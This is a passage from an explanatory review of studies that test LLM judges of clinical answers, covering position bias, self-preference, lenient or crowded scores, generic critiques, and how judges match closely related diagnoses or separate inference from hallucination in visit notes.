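The swapped-order test in Essen, which reversed many of the judges' verdicts, also showed which position they favoured. MedGemma matched the clinicians' majority 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second. For Magistral Small, the figures were 52% and 33%. The order made little difference for gpt-oss 120B, which matched the majority 50% and 48% of the time.

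Position bias also varies widely among newer models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on general questions and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B were also among the most repeatable judges, with test–retest reliability above 0.95.

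Pakull and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested favoured model-written text. When swapping the order of the summaries changed a verdict, the change favoured the model's summary much more often than the human-written one. For MedGemma, the figures were 32% and 2% of items. This difference may partly reflect position bias, because the swap that moved the model's summary into first place also gave it any advantage of being first.

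gpt-oss 120B's overall preferences are better evidence, since order had so little effect on it. The clinicians preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons and the model's in 7.4%, and called the rest ties. With examples in its prompt, gpt-oss 120B preferred the human-written summary in 66.3% and the model's in 33.7%, so it chose the model's more than four times as often as the clinicians did. Qwen3-235B Instruct wrote the model summaries, so self-preference might explain its own verdicts. But other judges shifted towards those summaries even more than it did, and the researchers suspect that models share a preference for the surface features of model prose.

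### Written rules and examples

The written rules came from the codebook used to train the human raters, yet adding them to the prompt increased the average pointwise error of all six judges. The increase was smallest for MedGemma and largest for Qwen3-235B Thinking. Examples reduced the error for three judges, slightly increased it for one and made no significant difference for Qwen3-Next 80B.

Pakull and colleagues suggest that a model already has a workable sense of words such as "thorough", and that examples refine that sense while a long definition displaces it. They did not test this explanation, and it doesn't fit the pass-or-fail results, where rules raised the detection rate of four judges by 7 to 10 percentage points. A definition may help more when the judge has to find a specific fault than when it has to rate a text on a scale.

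Examples in the prompt improved pairwise accuracy for all six judges, by as much as 14 points for gpt-oss 120B. In the pass-or-fail task, they raised Qwen3-Next 80B's detection rate by 17 points but lowered Qwen3-235B Instruct's by 15. No prompt improved any judge's results in all three formats, so a hospital would have to test each prompt with the judge and task it plans to use.

### Agreement without caution

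A judge can also match physicians' verdicts without matching how readily they admit they don't know. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedQADE, a test set of 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Five models answered each question, producing 19,000 answers. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges then marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained.

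All ten physicians marked the answers to a core set of 200 questions. To set a human standard, the researchers compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave an average kappa of 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, did about as well as a physician on this measure, with a kappa of 0.694 against the majority of all ten. GPT-5.4 Mini came next with 0.616, and the weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, had 0.327.

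The researchers measured caution by how often each rater abstained. Physicians and model judges received the same instructions, which told them to abstain only if they lacked the expertise to assess an answer confidently. The physicians also rated each question's difficulty, so the researchers could check whether raters abstained more often on harder questions.

| Rater | Abstention on the easiest questions | Abstention on the hardest questions |
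|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.5% |

The two judges whose ratings were closest to the physicians' did not abstain on any of the 19,000 answers. The two small judges that abstained most had the lowest kappas, and Qwen3 4B abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest. Kappa does not show how often a judge abstained, or on which questions, because the researchers left abstentions out of the calculation.

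A hospital can use a judge's abstentions to decide which answers to send to a physician. If the judge never abstains, the hospital can't tell from the verdicts alone which ones are wrong.

Still, the rates alone don't show that the judges were overconfident. The prompt told each model to act as a medical expert, which may have made it less likely to claim a lack of expertise. All the raters also saw a reference answer, which makes a definite verdict easier to reach. The physicians agreed poorly about which questions were hard. Philipp and colleagues point out that a better test would check whether a judge abstains on the answers it would have marked wrongly. If it does, its error rate on the remaining answers should fall as it abstains more often.

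### How the set of answers affects a reliability coefficient

Some researchers now assess judges with statistics that examiners developed for school and university tests. These statistics are attractive because they need no specialist ratings. But *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that they can reflect the answers being judged more than the judge itself.

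Zhu's main example is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which measures whether the items on a checklist rank a set of answers consistently. For a checklist of K yes-or-no items:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the total scores)

Here p is the share of answers that the judge credits with a given item, and the sum runs over all the items. If some answers contain most of the items and others contain few, the total scores vary widely and the coefficient is high. If all the answers are about equally good, the total scores vary little more than they would by chance, and the coefficient is close to zero even for a judge that makes no mistakes.

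Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, so that the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of the answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the items. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. This mediocre score therefore doesn't measure the judge's reliability, since a perfect judge would have scored about the same.

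The near-identical figures are partly a coincidence. Haiku's errors clustered in certain questions and answers, which raised the coefficient. If the same number of errors had been spread at random, the coefficient would have averaged 0.47. In Zhu's simulations, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68, while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.7%. A judge with a 10% error rate on one set and a judge with a 20% error rate on a more varied set both scored about 0.45.

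The error rates on the checklist items were much more informative. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which ones to rewrite. To calculate these rates, a developer needs correct verdicts for at least a sample of answers, and the borrowed statistics had seemed to make that work unnecessary.

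Agreement with human labels also depends on the answers being judged. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.47 on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and ranked fifth of 21 judges. On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify the objectively correct answer, its kappa was 0.28 and it ranked 20th. Claude Opus 4.6's kappa rose from 0.49 on MT-Bench to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Part of this must reflect real differences in what the judges can do, since the two sets test different abilities. A judge's kappa on one set of answers is therefore a poor guide to its kappa on another.

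### What agreement with people can prove

Chehbouni and colleagues object more broadly that agreement with human ratings is evidence of only one kind of validity, convergent validity, which means that two measures of the same thing give similar results. That evidence is worth little if the human ratings are a poor measure.

One example is SummEval, a set of rated news summaries that researchers often use to test judges. The original raters looked at five summaries together and scored each for fluency, meaning whether its individual sentences were well written and grammatical, on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies compared LLM judges with those ratings but changed the task. One used a new definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but added a confusing reference to "disfluency", and also tried a scale from 1 to 100. A third gave no definition. A correlation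 between these judges' scores and the original ratings therefore doesn't show that both measured the same quality.

Other kinds of validity need other tests. A judge has content validity if it considers everything that makes an answer good, and discriminant validity if its score for one quality doesn't depend on another quality. Chehbouni and colleagues also warn against trusting a judge because its explanations sound sensible. They cite studies that rated the explanations for coherence or stability without checking whether they reflected how the judge reached its verdict.

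*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a position paper without new experiments, and much of its evidence comes from general language tasks. Its complaint about careless human ratings applies less to the Essen audit, where specialists in the relevant fields did the rating and the baseline prompt gave the judges the same criteria. But better human ratings don't remove the other concerns. The Essen judges' pooled agreement was often high even though they overrated accuracy, a failure of validity that the agreement figure did not show.

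### Can a biased judge still rank versions of a system?

Developers often need to know only whether a new version of their system is better than the last. Pakull and colleagues accept that a judge with a known bias may still rank versions consistently, provided the test conditions stay fixed and the developers report the bias. A bias that affects every version equally doesn't change their order. But if the judge overrates the new version's style, the score will rise even if the medical content hasn't improved.

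*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compared seven versions of an AI agent built into a patient-record system, using 823 cases. LLM rankings agreed with clinicians' rankings about as well as clinicians' rankings agreed with each other. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.42 to 0.46 between clinicians and LLMs and 0.38 to 0.43 among clinicians. Neither level is high, because without ties a tau of 0.44 means that two rankings put 72% of pairs in the same order. The study attributes the match partly to better LLM-written rubrics and partly to scores bunching near the top of the scale, which made the versions hard for anyone to tell apart.

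Results are mixed when judges compare different systems rather than versions of the same one. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), four of five judges ranked the models identically on MindEval, a test with rubrics specific to its field. On MT-Bench, the same number of judges put three different models in first place. The study suggests that specific rubrics leave less room for judges' stylistic preferences.

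Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested the argument on general questions. Five judges compared answers from nine systems in 4,000 contests on which members of the public had already voted. Han and Kim had registered in advance a prediction that the median tau between the judges' rankings and the voters' would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.89, the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reached 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna reached 0.17. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so judges with these scores ordered about 2, 6 and 15 pairs differently from the voters.

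More verdicts did not reliably solve the problem. Voters clearly preferred one system in 23 of the pairs, and Opus 5.5 failed to recover their choice in eight of those, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Extra verdicts average out random errors but leave a consistent bias in place. The study shows that a judge's ranking needs its own check against human rankings, but it doesn't show which judges were right about the answers, because the voters were not specialists.

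Keeping the test fixed also means keeping the same mix of document types, because a judge's errors can differ between them. In the Essen data, gpt-oss 120B overrated the usefulness of report summaries by about half a point and underrated that of nursing summaries by a fifth of a point. If a developer tested one version mostly on reports and the next mostly on nursing records, the judge's usefulness scores could fall even if the summaries were just as useful.

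## Do judges assess the clinical case or only how the answer reads?

An assessment is generic if it would fit almost any fluent answer, whatever the facts of the case. For example, "clear, well organised and considers several diagnoses" could describe an answer whether or not it names the right disease. "Recommends penicillin to a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy" is specific because it depends on that patient's record.

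Generic assessment takes several forms. A judge may reward fluency, so that a well-written wrong answer scores as well as a right one. It may give scores in a narrow band, whatever the quality of the answers. It may also write critiques that name no particular fault. One form can occur without the others. For example, a judge that gives every answer 3 out of 4 has a narrow range of scores but does not favour good prose.

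### Approving answers that specialists had failed

Li and colleagues list the overrating of fluent but weak reasoning among the known biases of judges in healthcare. Ajmal, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *CLExEval*, looked for it in the diagnosis of rare diseases. Four clinicians chose 40 complex case reports, and the researchers prepared five versions of each:

- the complete report
- the report without the name of the diagnosis
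- the same, with the strongest clue also removed
- the same, with the two strongest clues removed or made vague
- an abstract version that left out or generalised most major clues, such as the patient's age or the timing of symptoms

GPT-4o mini and HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, a small model with medical training, diagnosed all 200 versions. Each wrote out its reasoning and then a final answer. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the answers on seven criteria, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Two of the four scored each answer, which produced 5,600 scores. The intraclass correlation between raters was 0.80.

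Removing clues from the reports hurt the diagnoses much more than the prose. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 95% on the complete reports, which contained the diagnosis, to 32.5% on the most abstract versions. On those versions, diagnostic precision averaged 0.45, but GPT-4o mini still scored 0.88 for communication.

The researchers then collected 142 failures, where the human raters had given an answer 0.25 or less on some criterion. Four judges graded them, each with the full case, the rubric, the whole answer and the correct diagnosis. A score of 0.75 or more counted as approval.

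| Judge | Failures with a valid score | Failures approved |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 138 | 138 (100%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 | 126 (88.7%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 141 | 80 (56.7%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 142 | 68 (47.9%) |

These are large disagreements, since a middling score of 0.5 did not count as approval. In one case, judges gave full marks to a diagnosis that put a newborn's blockage in the wrong part of the gut.

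### Strict on the diagnosis, lenient on the reasoning

GPT-4o mini's 47.9% combines very different results. The model approved only 15.5% of the wrong diagnoses but 97.0% of the failures in differential reasoning, the weighing of alternative diagnoses against the evidence. It could check a diagnosis against the correct one in its prompt, but the prompt had no equivalent for the reasoning. Grading the reasoning required knowledge of which alternatives were plausible for the patient and which findings ruled them out.

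Having the correct diagnosis did not help every judge. Llama 3.1 8B had it and still approved 81.0% of the wrong diagnoses. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B was the strictest judge of differential reasoning, but it still approved a third of the answers that failed on it.

Ajmal and colleagues attribute the approvals largely to fluent, well-structured prose. This is plausible, but they did not compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same answer, and some of their results fit other explanations better. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B approved every answer that the raters had failed on communication because it was unclear or badly presented. A judge swayed by good writing should have marked those answers down, so the model's approvals look more like general leniency.

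Judges may also have given credit for a passing mention of the right disease. They saw GPT-4o mini's reasoning as well as its final answers, and in 59 of its 86 wrong diagnoses, the reasoning mentioned the correct diagnosis before the model settled on another.

The study also reports self-preference. HuatuoGPT-o1 8B scored its own answers 0.096 points higher than the other judges did, and GPT-4o mini scored its own 0.051 points higher. But HuatuoGPT-o1 8B approved every failure it scored, so its gap may come from scoring all answers highly, not just its own.

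A more serious weakness is that Ajmal and colleagues don't report how often the judges approved sound answers. GPT-4o mini withheld approval from 52% of the failures. Its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate would be 0.47 if it approved 95% of sound answers, but only 0.12 if it approved 60% of them. The missing figure hardly matters for HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, because that model flagged no failures.

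The 142 failures came from only 40 cases, so they are not independent, and all 40 cases were unusual. Three of the judges were 8-billion-parameter models and the fourth was a small model from 2024. The approval rates are good evidence against using these judges on their own, but they can't be applied to much larger models.

*DongYuan* (2026), a paper on digestive disorders in combined Chinese and Western medicine, provides evidence that a judge can assess more than how fluently an answer is written. The researchers paraphrased answers that experts had approved, then wrote equally fluent versions with important medical facts changed. The judge scored the altered versions 38.3% lower overall and 47.0% lower on a criterion for invented content. A judge that assessed only the prose would have scored both versions about the same. However, the average drop doesn't show how many altered answers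 still scored well, and a changed fact may be easier to notice than a poor argument.

### Scores crowded at the top of the scale

Judges can bunch their scores in the middle of a scale or at the top. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided extreme scores. This is a particular problem in clinical screening, where mistakes at the ends of the scale have the worst consequences. Judges grading exam essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) showed the same pattern. Out of 1,000 points, they scored the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below it.

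Language models judging clinical answers often score them too high. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) describes this leniency across several clinical settings, and notes that researchers have not tested whether it has the same cause as judges' preference for long answers. In the Rwandan study, however, GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on most criteria.

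*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually detailed score distributions. Eight models worked through 190 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in two formats, free-form and structured, producing 3,040 reports. For each case, a model played up to five specialists, who wrote separate opinions and then reviewed a joint report until they agreed or had completed five rounds. The judge, gpt-oss 120B, scored each report from 0 to 3 on eight criteria.

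The researchers had tuned the judge's prompts on physicians' ratings of reports on other cases, then tested the judge on cases they had held back. The last column below gives the average difference between the judge's ratings and the physicians' ratings in that test.

| Criterion | Average score, free-form reports | Average score, structured reports | Average error against physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
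| Reasoning coherence | 2.82 | 2.82 | 0.89 |
| Differential diagnosis | 2.81 | 2.77 | 0.56 |
| Problem prioritisation | 2.77 | 2.83 | 0.70 |
| Data use | 2.69 | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| Management | 2.44 | 2.74 | 0.50 |
| Factual grounding | 2.35 | 2.39 | 0.63 |
| Safety | 2.24 | 2.13 | 1.07 |
| Clinical conclusion | 1.42 | 1.38 | 1.67 |

The judge gave the top score of 3 to 90.4% of the reports for reasoning coherence, 81.5% for prioritisation and 80.9% for differential diagnosis. Two reports picked at random would both score 3 for coherence about 82% of the time (0.904²), so the coherence score could rarely separate them.

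The reports may simply have been good, since some of the models were recent and strong and every report had been through review. Human ratings also become less informative as quality rises. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, clinicians' rankings agreed more closely (tau of 0.47–0.57) before the notes improved.

Physicians would have to score the same 3,040 reports to settle whether the judge's high scores were deserved. The average errors offer some evidence. If the judge had given every report in the check a 3 for coherence, an error of 0.89 would mean that the physicians averaged about 2.1. That would suggest leniency, but the physicians rated only a small sample, and the average error alone doesn't show whether the judge scored higher or lower than they did. The error for differential diagnosis was smaller, so the high scores there could more plausibly have been deserved.

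Judges can give mostly high scores even when the answers are poor. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 1,281 health answers, 77% of which were incomplete by clinicians' criteria. On a three-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B flagged only 4% of the incomplete answers. This was partly because the scale, unlike the clinicians' criteria, allowed minor omissions. But changing the cut-off would not have helped much, because the judge gave complete and incomplete answers nearly the same range of scores. Its AUROC for telling them apart was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

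In *AI Consilium*, scores were high except on the clinical conclusion, where 62.8% were 0 or 1. This was also the only criterion for which the judge saw the published diagnosis, so it may have found faults there that it could not recognise elsewhere. But the scores may also be lower because diagnosing a rare case correctly is harder than arguing coherently, and a model can argue coherently for the wrong diagnosis.

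Showing the judge the diagnosis for every criterion might not have made the other scores much stricter. Ajmal and colleagues did this, and GPT-4o mini still approved nearly all the faulty differential reasoning. A reference diagnosis seems to help mainly with grading the diagnosis, so a judge of clinical reasoning probably also needs reference reasoning.

The judge's low scores for the conclusion may not be right either. Its average error on this criterion was 1.67 points. Picking one of the four scores at random would give an average error of at most 1.5 points, whatever scores the physicians gave. The published errors include a penalty, which may inflate the figure, but the judge and the physicians evidently graded conclusions very differently.

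Scores that are close together can still give some information about which system is better. Average coherence in the structured reports ranged from 2.50 for Qwen3-Next 80B to 2.97 for GPT-5.6-Sol, and the judge ranked the eight models in the same order in both formats. However, the judge, gpt-oss 120B, was itself one of the eight models and ranked second. It gave full marks for management to every free-form report of its own that it scored, while GPT-5.6-Sol, which ranked first overall, averaged 2.77. Self-preference could explain this, or gpt-oss 120B may write fuller treatment plans.

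### Predicting the verdict without the answer

Another way to test for generic assessment is to predict a judge's verdict without seeing the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by clinicians. Four small models wrote answers, and Qwen2.5 7B judged whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict these verdicts from the text of the criterion alone.

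The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Bagaria and colleagues call the clues in the wording "rubric artifacts". For example, words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet.

This doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most answers advise the patient to see a doctor, but few give the correct dose of an uncommon drug. Suppose half the criteria are easy and 90% of answers meet them, while the other half are hard and 10% of answers meet them. A classifier that predicted "met" for every easy criterion and "unmet" for every hard one would have a balanced accuracy of 0.90, even if the judge read every answer and made no mistakes.

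Predictability would count against the judge if its verdicts were easier to predict than specialists' verdicts on the same answers. Bagaria and colleagues did not make that comparison, and they say their results do not establish a cause. They also ran two tests that bear more directly on whether the judge uses the answer.

In the first, Mistral 7B wrote one answer to meet a criterion and another to violate it. The judge assessed 493 such pairs:

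| Judge's verdicts on the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Passed only the answer written to meet the criterion | 186 (37.7%) |
| Gave both answers the same verdict | 219 (44.4%) |
| Passed only the answer written to violate the criterion | 88 (17.8%) |

The flag rates differ by (186 − 88) / 493, or about 0.20, so the judge responded to the content of the answers, but only weakly. The researchers inspected the pairs, but some of the errors may still be due to Mistral 7B, a small model that may not always have written what it was asked to.

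The second test kept the answer the same and had Mistral 7B reverse the criterion. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers by Gemma 7B and 32.2% of those by Llama 3.1 8B. Most often, it marked the answer as meeting neither the criterion nor its opposite. That can be correct, because an answer that never mentions antibiotics neither recommends them nor advises against them. The low percentages are therefore weaker evidence of generic judging than they seem. Both tests used a 7-billion-parameter judge, and a larger one might do much better.

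### Critiques that miss the particular fault

Few clinical studies have measured the specificity of judges' written critiques. DeLucia and colleagues come closest, and believe they are the first to systematically compare judges' reasons with clinicians' notes, omission by omission. They used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM 70B as judges, and their material included 540 further answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health.

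In 8,725 assessments, the answer was incomplete according to both the judge and the clinical standard. The judge's critique fully covered the clinician's concern in 24.6% of them, partly covered it in 45.2%, and named entirely different omissions in 30.2%.

One of these answers was about weightlifting during pregnancy. The clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's critique was that it didn't say when to stop exercising and seek care, or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia that would make exercise unsafe. These points are reasonable, but they would apply to almost any answer about exercise in pregnancy. A developer who used that critique to revise the answer would add more general warnings and still omit the one about falling weights.

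Judges sometimes failed answers that met the clinical standard, most often because the answer left out something the clinicians considered inessential. Such omissions accounted for between 50% and 81% of these false alarms, depending on the rubric.

The match rates warrant some caution. GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, also decided whether the critiques matched. For the HealthBench answers, the clinical standard came from GPT-4.1 applying criteria that clinicians had written. A critique also counted as a full match if it named the clinician's concern among many others, so a judge could score well by listing every common omission.

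A critique that differs from the clinician's may name another real fault in the answer, so the difference alone doesn't show that the critique is generic. A more direct test would be to attach each critique to a different answer on a similar topic and ask specialists whether it still fits. A developer would learn little about either answer from a critique that fitted both equally well.

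## Can judges tell closely related clinical concepts apart?

A judge can treat two different clinical concepts as the same, for example by accepting "heart attack" for a patient who had a cardiac arrest, and so let wrong answers pass. It can also confuse two criteria of a rubric, for example by marking an answer down for clarity because one of its facts is wrong. All the scores then rise and fall together, so a developer can't tell which quality needs work.

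### Two blockages in a newborn's gut

One of the rare cases that Ajmal and colleagues used shows how close two different diagnoses can be. A five-day-old boy weighing 1,700 grams had been vomiting since birth, without bile, and had not passed any stool. His first X-ray showed one gas bubble, in the stomach, and a later one showed two. The correct diagnosis was type C pyloric atresia, but HuatuoGPT-o1 8B answered duodenal atresia. LLM judges gave the model's answer full marks, while the human raters gave it zero.

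In pyloric atresia, the outlet of the stomach is closed. In type C, a gap separates the stomach from the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. In duodenal atresia, the duodenum is closed, usually below the point where bile enters. Both conditions stop milk from passing and cause vomiting soon after birth. With duodenal atresia, the vomit is usually green with bile and the X-ray typically shows two bubbles, while with pyloric atresia the vomit is usually free of bile and the X-ray typically shows one bubble. The boy's second X-ray suggested duodenal atresia, but his first X-ray and bile-free vomit suggested pyloric atresia.

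The difference matters because surgeons have to repair a different part of the gut in each condition. Pyloric atresia also sometimes occurs with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister easily, while duodenal atresia often occurs with Down syndrome. A team with the wrong diagnosis may look for the wrong accompanying condition.

HuatuoGPT-o1 8B's reasoning listed both pyloric atresia and duodenal atresia as plausible, then favoured duodenal atresia. It also mentioned that the surgeons had joined the duodenum to the stomach, which fits a blockage at the stomach's outlet better than the blockage it described in the third part of the duodenum. GPT-4o mini gave the same wrong diagnosis and did not list pyloric atresia as an alternative.

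The judges had the correct diagnosis in their prompts. They may have considered the two blockages close enough, or given credit because the reasoning mentioned the right one. They may also have been lenient, as several of these judges were on other criteria. A single case can't show which explanation is right, but a small experiment could. If the judges rejected the answer once the reasoning was removed, they had probably accepted it because of the passing mention. If they accepted "duodenal atresia" but rejected an unrelated disease, the similarity of the two conditions was probably the reason.

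### Is a differently worded diagnosis the same disease?

Any judge that compares a diagnosis with a reference answer has to decide whether the diagnosis is a synonym, a broader or narrower term, or another disease. Shared words are a poor guide. "Erythema migrans" and "early skin manifestation of Lyme disease" are the same condition but have no words in common. Tinea nigra and tinea manuum share a word and can both affect the palm, but they are different fungal infections.

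Judging whether a broader term matches a narrower one is harder because the right verdict depends on the purpose. "Pneumonia" may be an adequate match for "pneumococcal pneumonia" if the goal is to establish whether the patient has a lung infection, but not if it is to choose an antibiotic.

In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,035 diagnostic cases from medical exams and teaching materials, with the findings spread over several turns of conversation. The models had to name the disease without seeing the answer options. A text-matching program scored the easy answers, and GPT-5-mini judged the rest. The judge saw the question and the original answer options, but not the answer key or the full case. It had to pick the option that named the same disease as the model's answer, or say that none did.

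Under its instructions, synonyms and different stages or degrees of severity counted as the same disease, but complications and other diseases that a doctor would consider for the same symptoms did not. The instructions did not cover answers that were broader or narrower than the option.

Two resident physicians independently checked 70 of these diagnoses, half of which the judge had accepted as correct. They did not see the judge's decisions. They chose the same option as the judge in 80.7% of ratings (kappa 0.72), almost as often as they agreed with each other (84.6% of items, kappa 0.75).

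However, nearly all of the judge's mistakes were accepting answers it should have rejected. The physicians agreed with the judge in only 46 of 67 ratings (68.7%) of answers it had accepted. In 68 ratings of answers it had rejected, they found one missed match. In most of the unconfirmed matches, the judge had accepted a neighbouring diagnosis, such as a disease linked to the correct one or a narrower version of it.

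This leniency can change a headline result. Text matching alone gave the seven models an average accuracy of 35%, and the judge's extra matches raised it to 57%. If 31% of those extra matches were wrong, as the physicians' ratings suggest, the average would be about 50%:

35 + (57 − 35) × 0.69 ≈ 50

This estimate is rough because the physicians checked only 35 accepted answers. If it is about right, removing the answer options lowered the models' accuracy from 76.9% by even more than Fang and colleagues reported.

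Comparisons between conditions were more robust. The models abandoned correct diagnoses more often when experienced clinicians were said to favour a wrong one than when untrained neighbours were. This held for all seven models with or without the judge, although for MedGemma 27B the gap in accuracy was 37 points with the judge and 26 without it. Running the judge again would not have removed its leniency, since only about 3% of the labels changed when the researchers rescored 6,102 conversations.

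### Judges that reject too many matches

Other judges err in the opposite direction. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if two answers to a French medical question meant the same thing. Five models each answered 100 questions, and a physician specialising in neurovascular medicine judged 150 of the 500 answers equivalent to the reference answers. A second clinician checked ten answers and agreed on nine.

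The judges received the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and had to return 1 if the two answers were equivalent and 0 if they were not. The counts below follow from the precision and recall that Belmadani and colleagues report. The last column is the share of equivalent answers accepted minus the share of non-equivalent answers accepted, as in Youden's J.

| Judge | Equivalent answers accepted (of 150) | Non-equivalent answers accepted (of 350) | Accuracy | Difference in acceptance rates |
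|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 48 (32%) | 15 (4%) | 76.6% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 (44%) | 35 (10%) | 76.2% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 84 (56%) | 46 (13%) | 77.6% | 0.43 |
| MedGemma 27B | 108 (72%) | 99 (28%) | 71.8% | 0.44 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 147 (98%) | 262 (75%) | 47.0% | 0.23 |
| Phi-3.5-mini after training | 95 (63%) | 88 (25%) | 71.4% | 0.38 |

GPT-5.1 rejected two-thirds of the answers that the physician considered equivalent. Its accuracy still looks respectable because most of the answers were not equivalent, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 70%. Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, accepted almost everything. These two models were the worst at telling equivalent answers from the rest.

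Training made Phi-3.5-mini stricter and also improved its discrimination. The researchers used only 184 examples, made from 100 clinician-labelled answers, plus mismatched answers and paraphrases of reference answers. The difference in acceptance rates rose from 0.23 to 0.38, close to the result for much larger judges.

The judges' verdicts also depended on which model had written the answer. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were especially likely to reject short but equivalent answers from a fine-tuned Llama model. Qwen3-Next 80B did best on answers from other Qwen models. A judge that requires every detail of a long reference answer will reject a short answer even when the two have the same medical meaning.

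*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found a similar strictness in GPT-5, which judged answers to questions about medical images alongside two Qwen models. The three judges disagreed on 55 answers. GPT-5 rejected 27 of these that both Qwen judges accepted, and a human expert agreed with the Qwen judges on 23 of them. Because these were all disputed answers, the result doesn't show how often GPT-5 was wrong overall.

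GPT-5-mini was lenient in one study and GPT-5.1 was strict in another, but the difference may come from the tasks as much as from the models. Fang and colleagues asked the judge which option on a short list, if any, named the same disease as the answer being graded. The judge could answer "none", but seeing the list may still have led it to match a vague answer to the nearest option. Belmadani and colleagues asked whether a whole answer was equivalent to a reference, which encourages the judge to look for differences. Neither study sorted the wrong answers by how close they were to the right one, so the only direct evidence about near-identical diagnoses in these studies is the atresia case and the physicians' check of 35 accepted answers. A stronger test would pair each correct diagnosis with a synonym, a closely related disease and an unrelated disease, and measure how often the judge accepted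 each.

### Clinical inference or hallucination?

A judge that checks an answer against a patient's own words also has to distinguish hallucinations, which a model invents without support from its source, from clinical inferences. A doctor writing up a visit adds things that nobody said, such as a diagnosis that explains the symptoms. A judge that treats everything unsaid as invented will flag these inferences along with the hallucinations.

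Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, studied this confusion in SOAP notes. These visit notes record what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the likely diagnosis (assessment) and the next steps (plan). A language model wrote notes from 100 doctor-patient conversations, and an LLM judge checked each claim in the notes. At first, the judge had instructions to flag anything the conversation did not state directly.

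Under the revised instructions, the judge had to accept a paraphrase, a medical term for something the patient had described, or an inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. A drug's brand and generic names counted as equivalent. The judge also had to look for support across all four sections of the note, having previously missed links between them. It could call a claim a hallucination only after looking for a direct statement, a synonym and a reasonable inference. It still had to flag some claims, including any drug or dose with no basis in the conversation and anything that contradicted the conversation. For each claim, the judge also received relevant entries from standard medical vocabularies and drug lists.

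One conversation was about a man with burning stomach pain who had taken ibuprofen daily for six months. The table gives some of the claims the researchers use to compare the two sets of instructions.

| Claim | Basis in the conversation | First instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nausea without emesis" | Patient has nausea but no vomiting | Flagged | Accepted |
| Takes lisinopril | Patient takes Zestril, a brand of lisinopril | Flagged | Accepted |
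| Peptic ulcer disease | Symptoms, ibuprofen use and a test for ulcer-causing bacteria | Flagged | Accepted |
| "Alert, in no acute distress" | Doctor makes no such comment | Flagged | Accepted |
| Family history of colorectal cancer | None | Flagged | Flagged |
| Allergic to sulfonamides | Patient reports an allergy only to penicillin | Flagged | Flagged |

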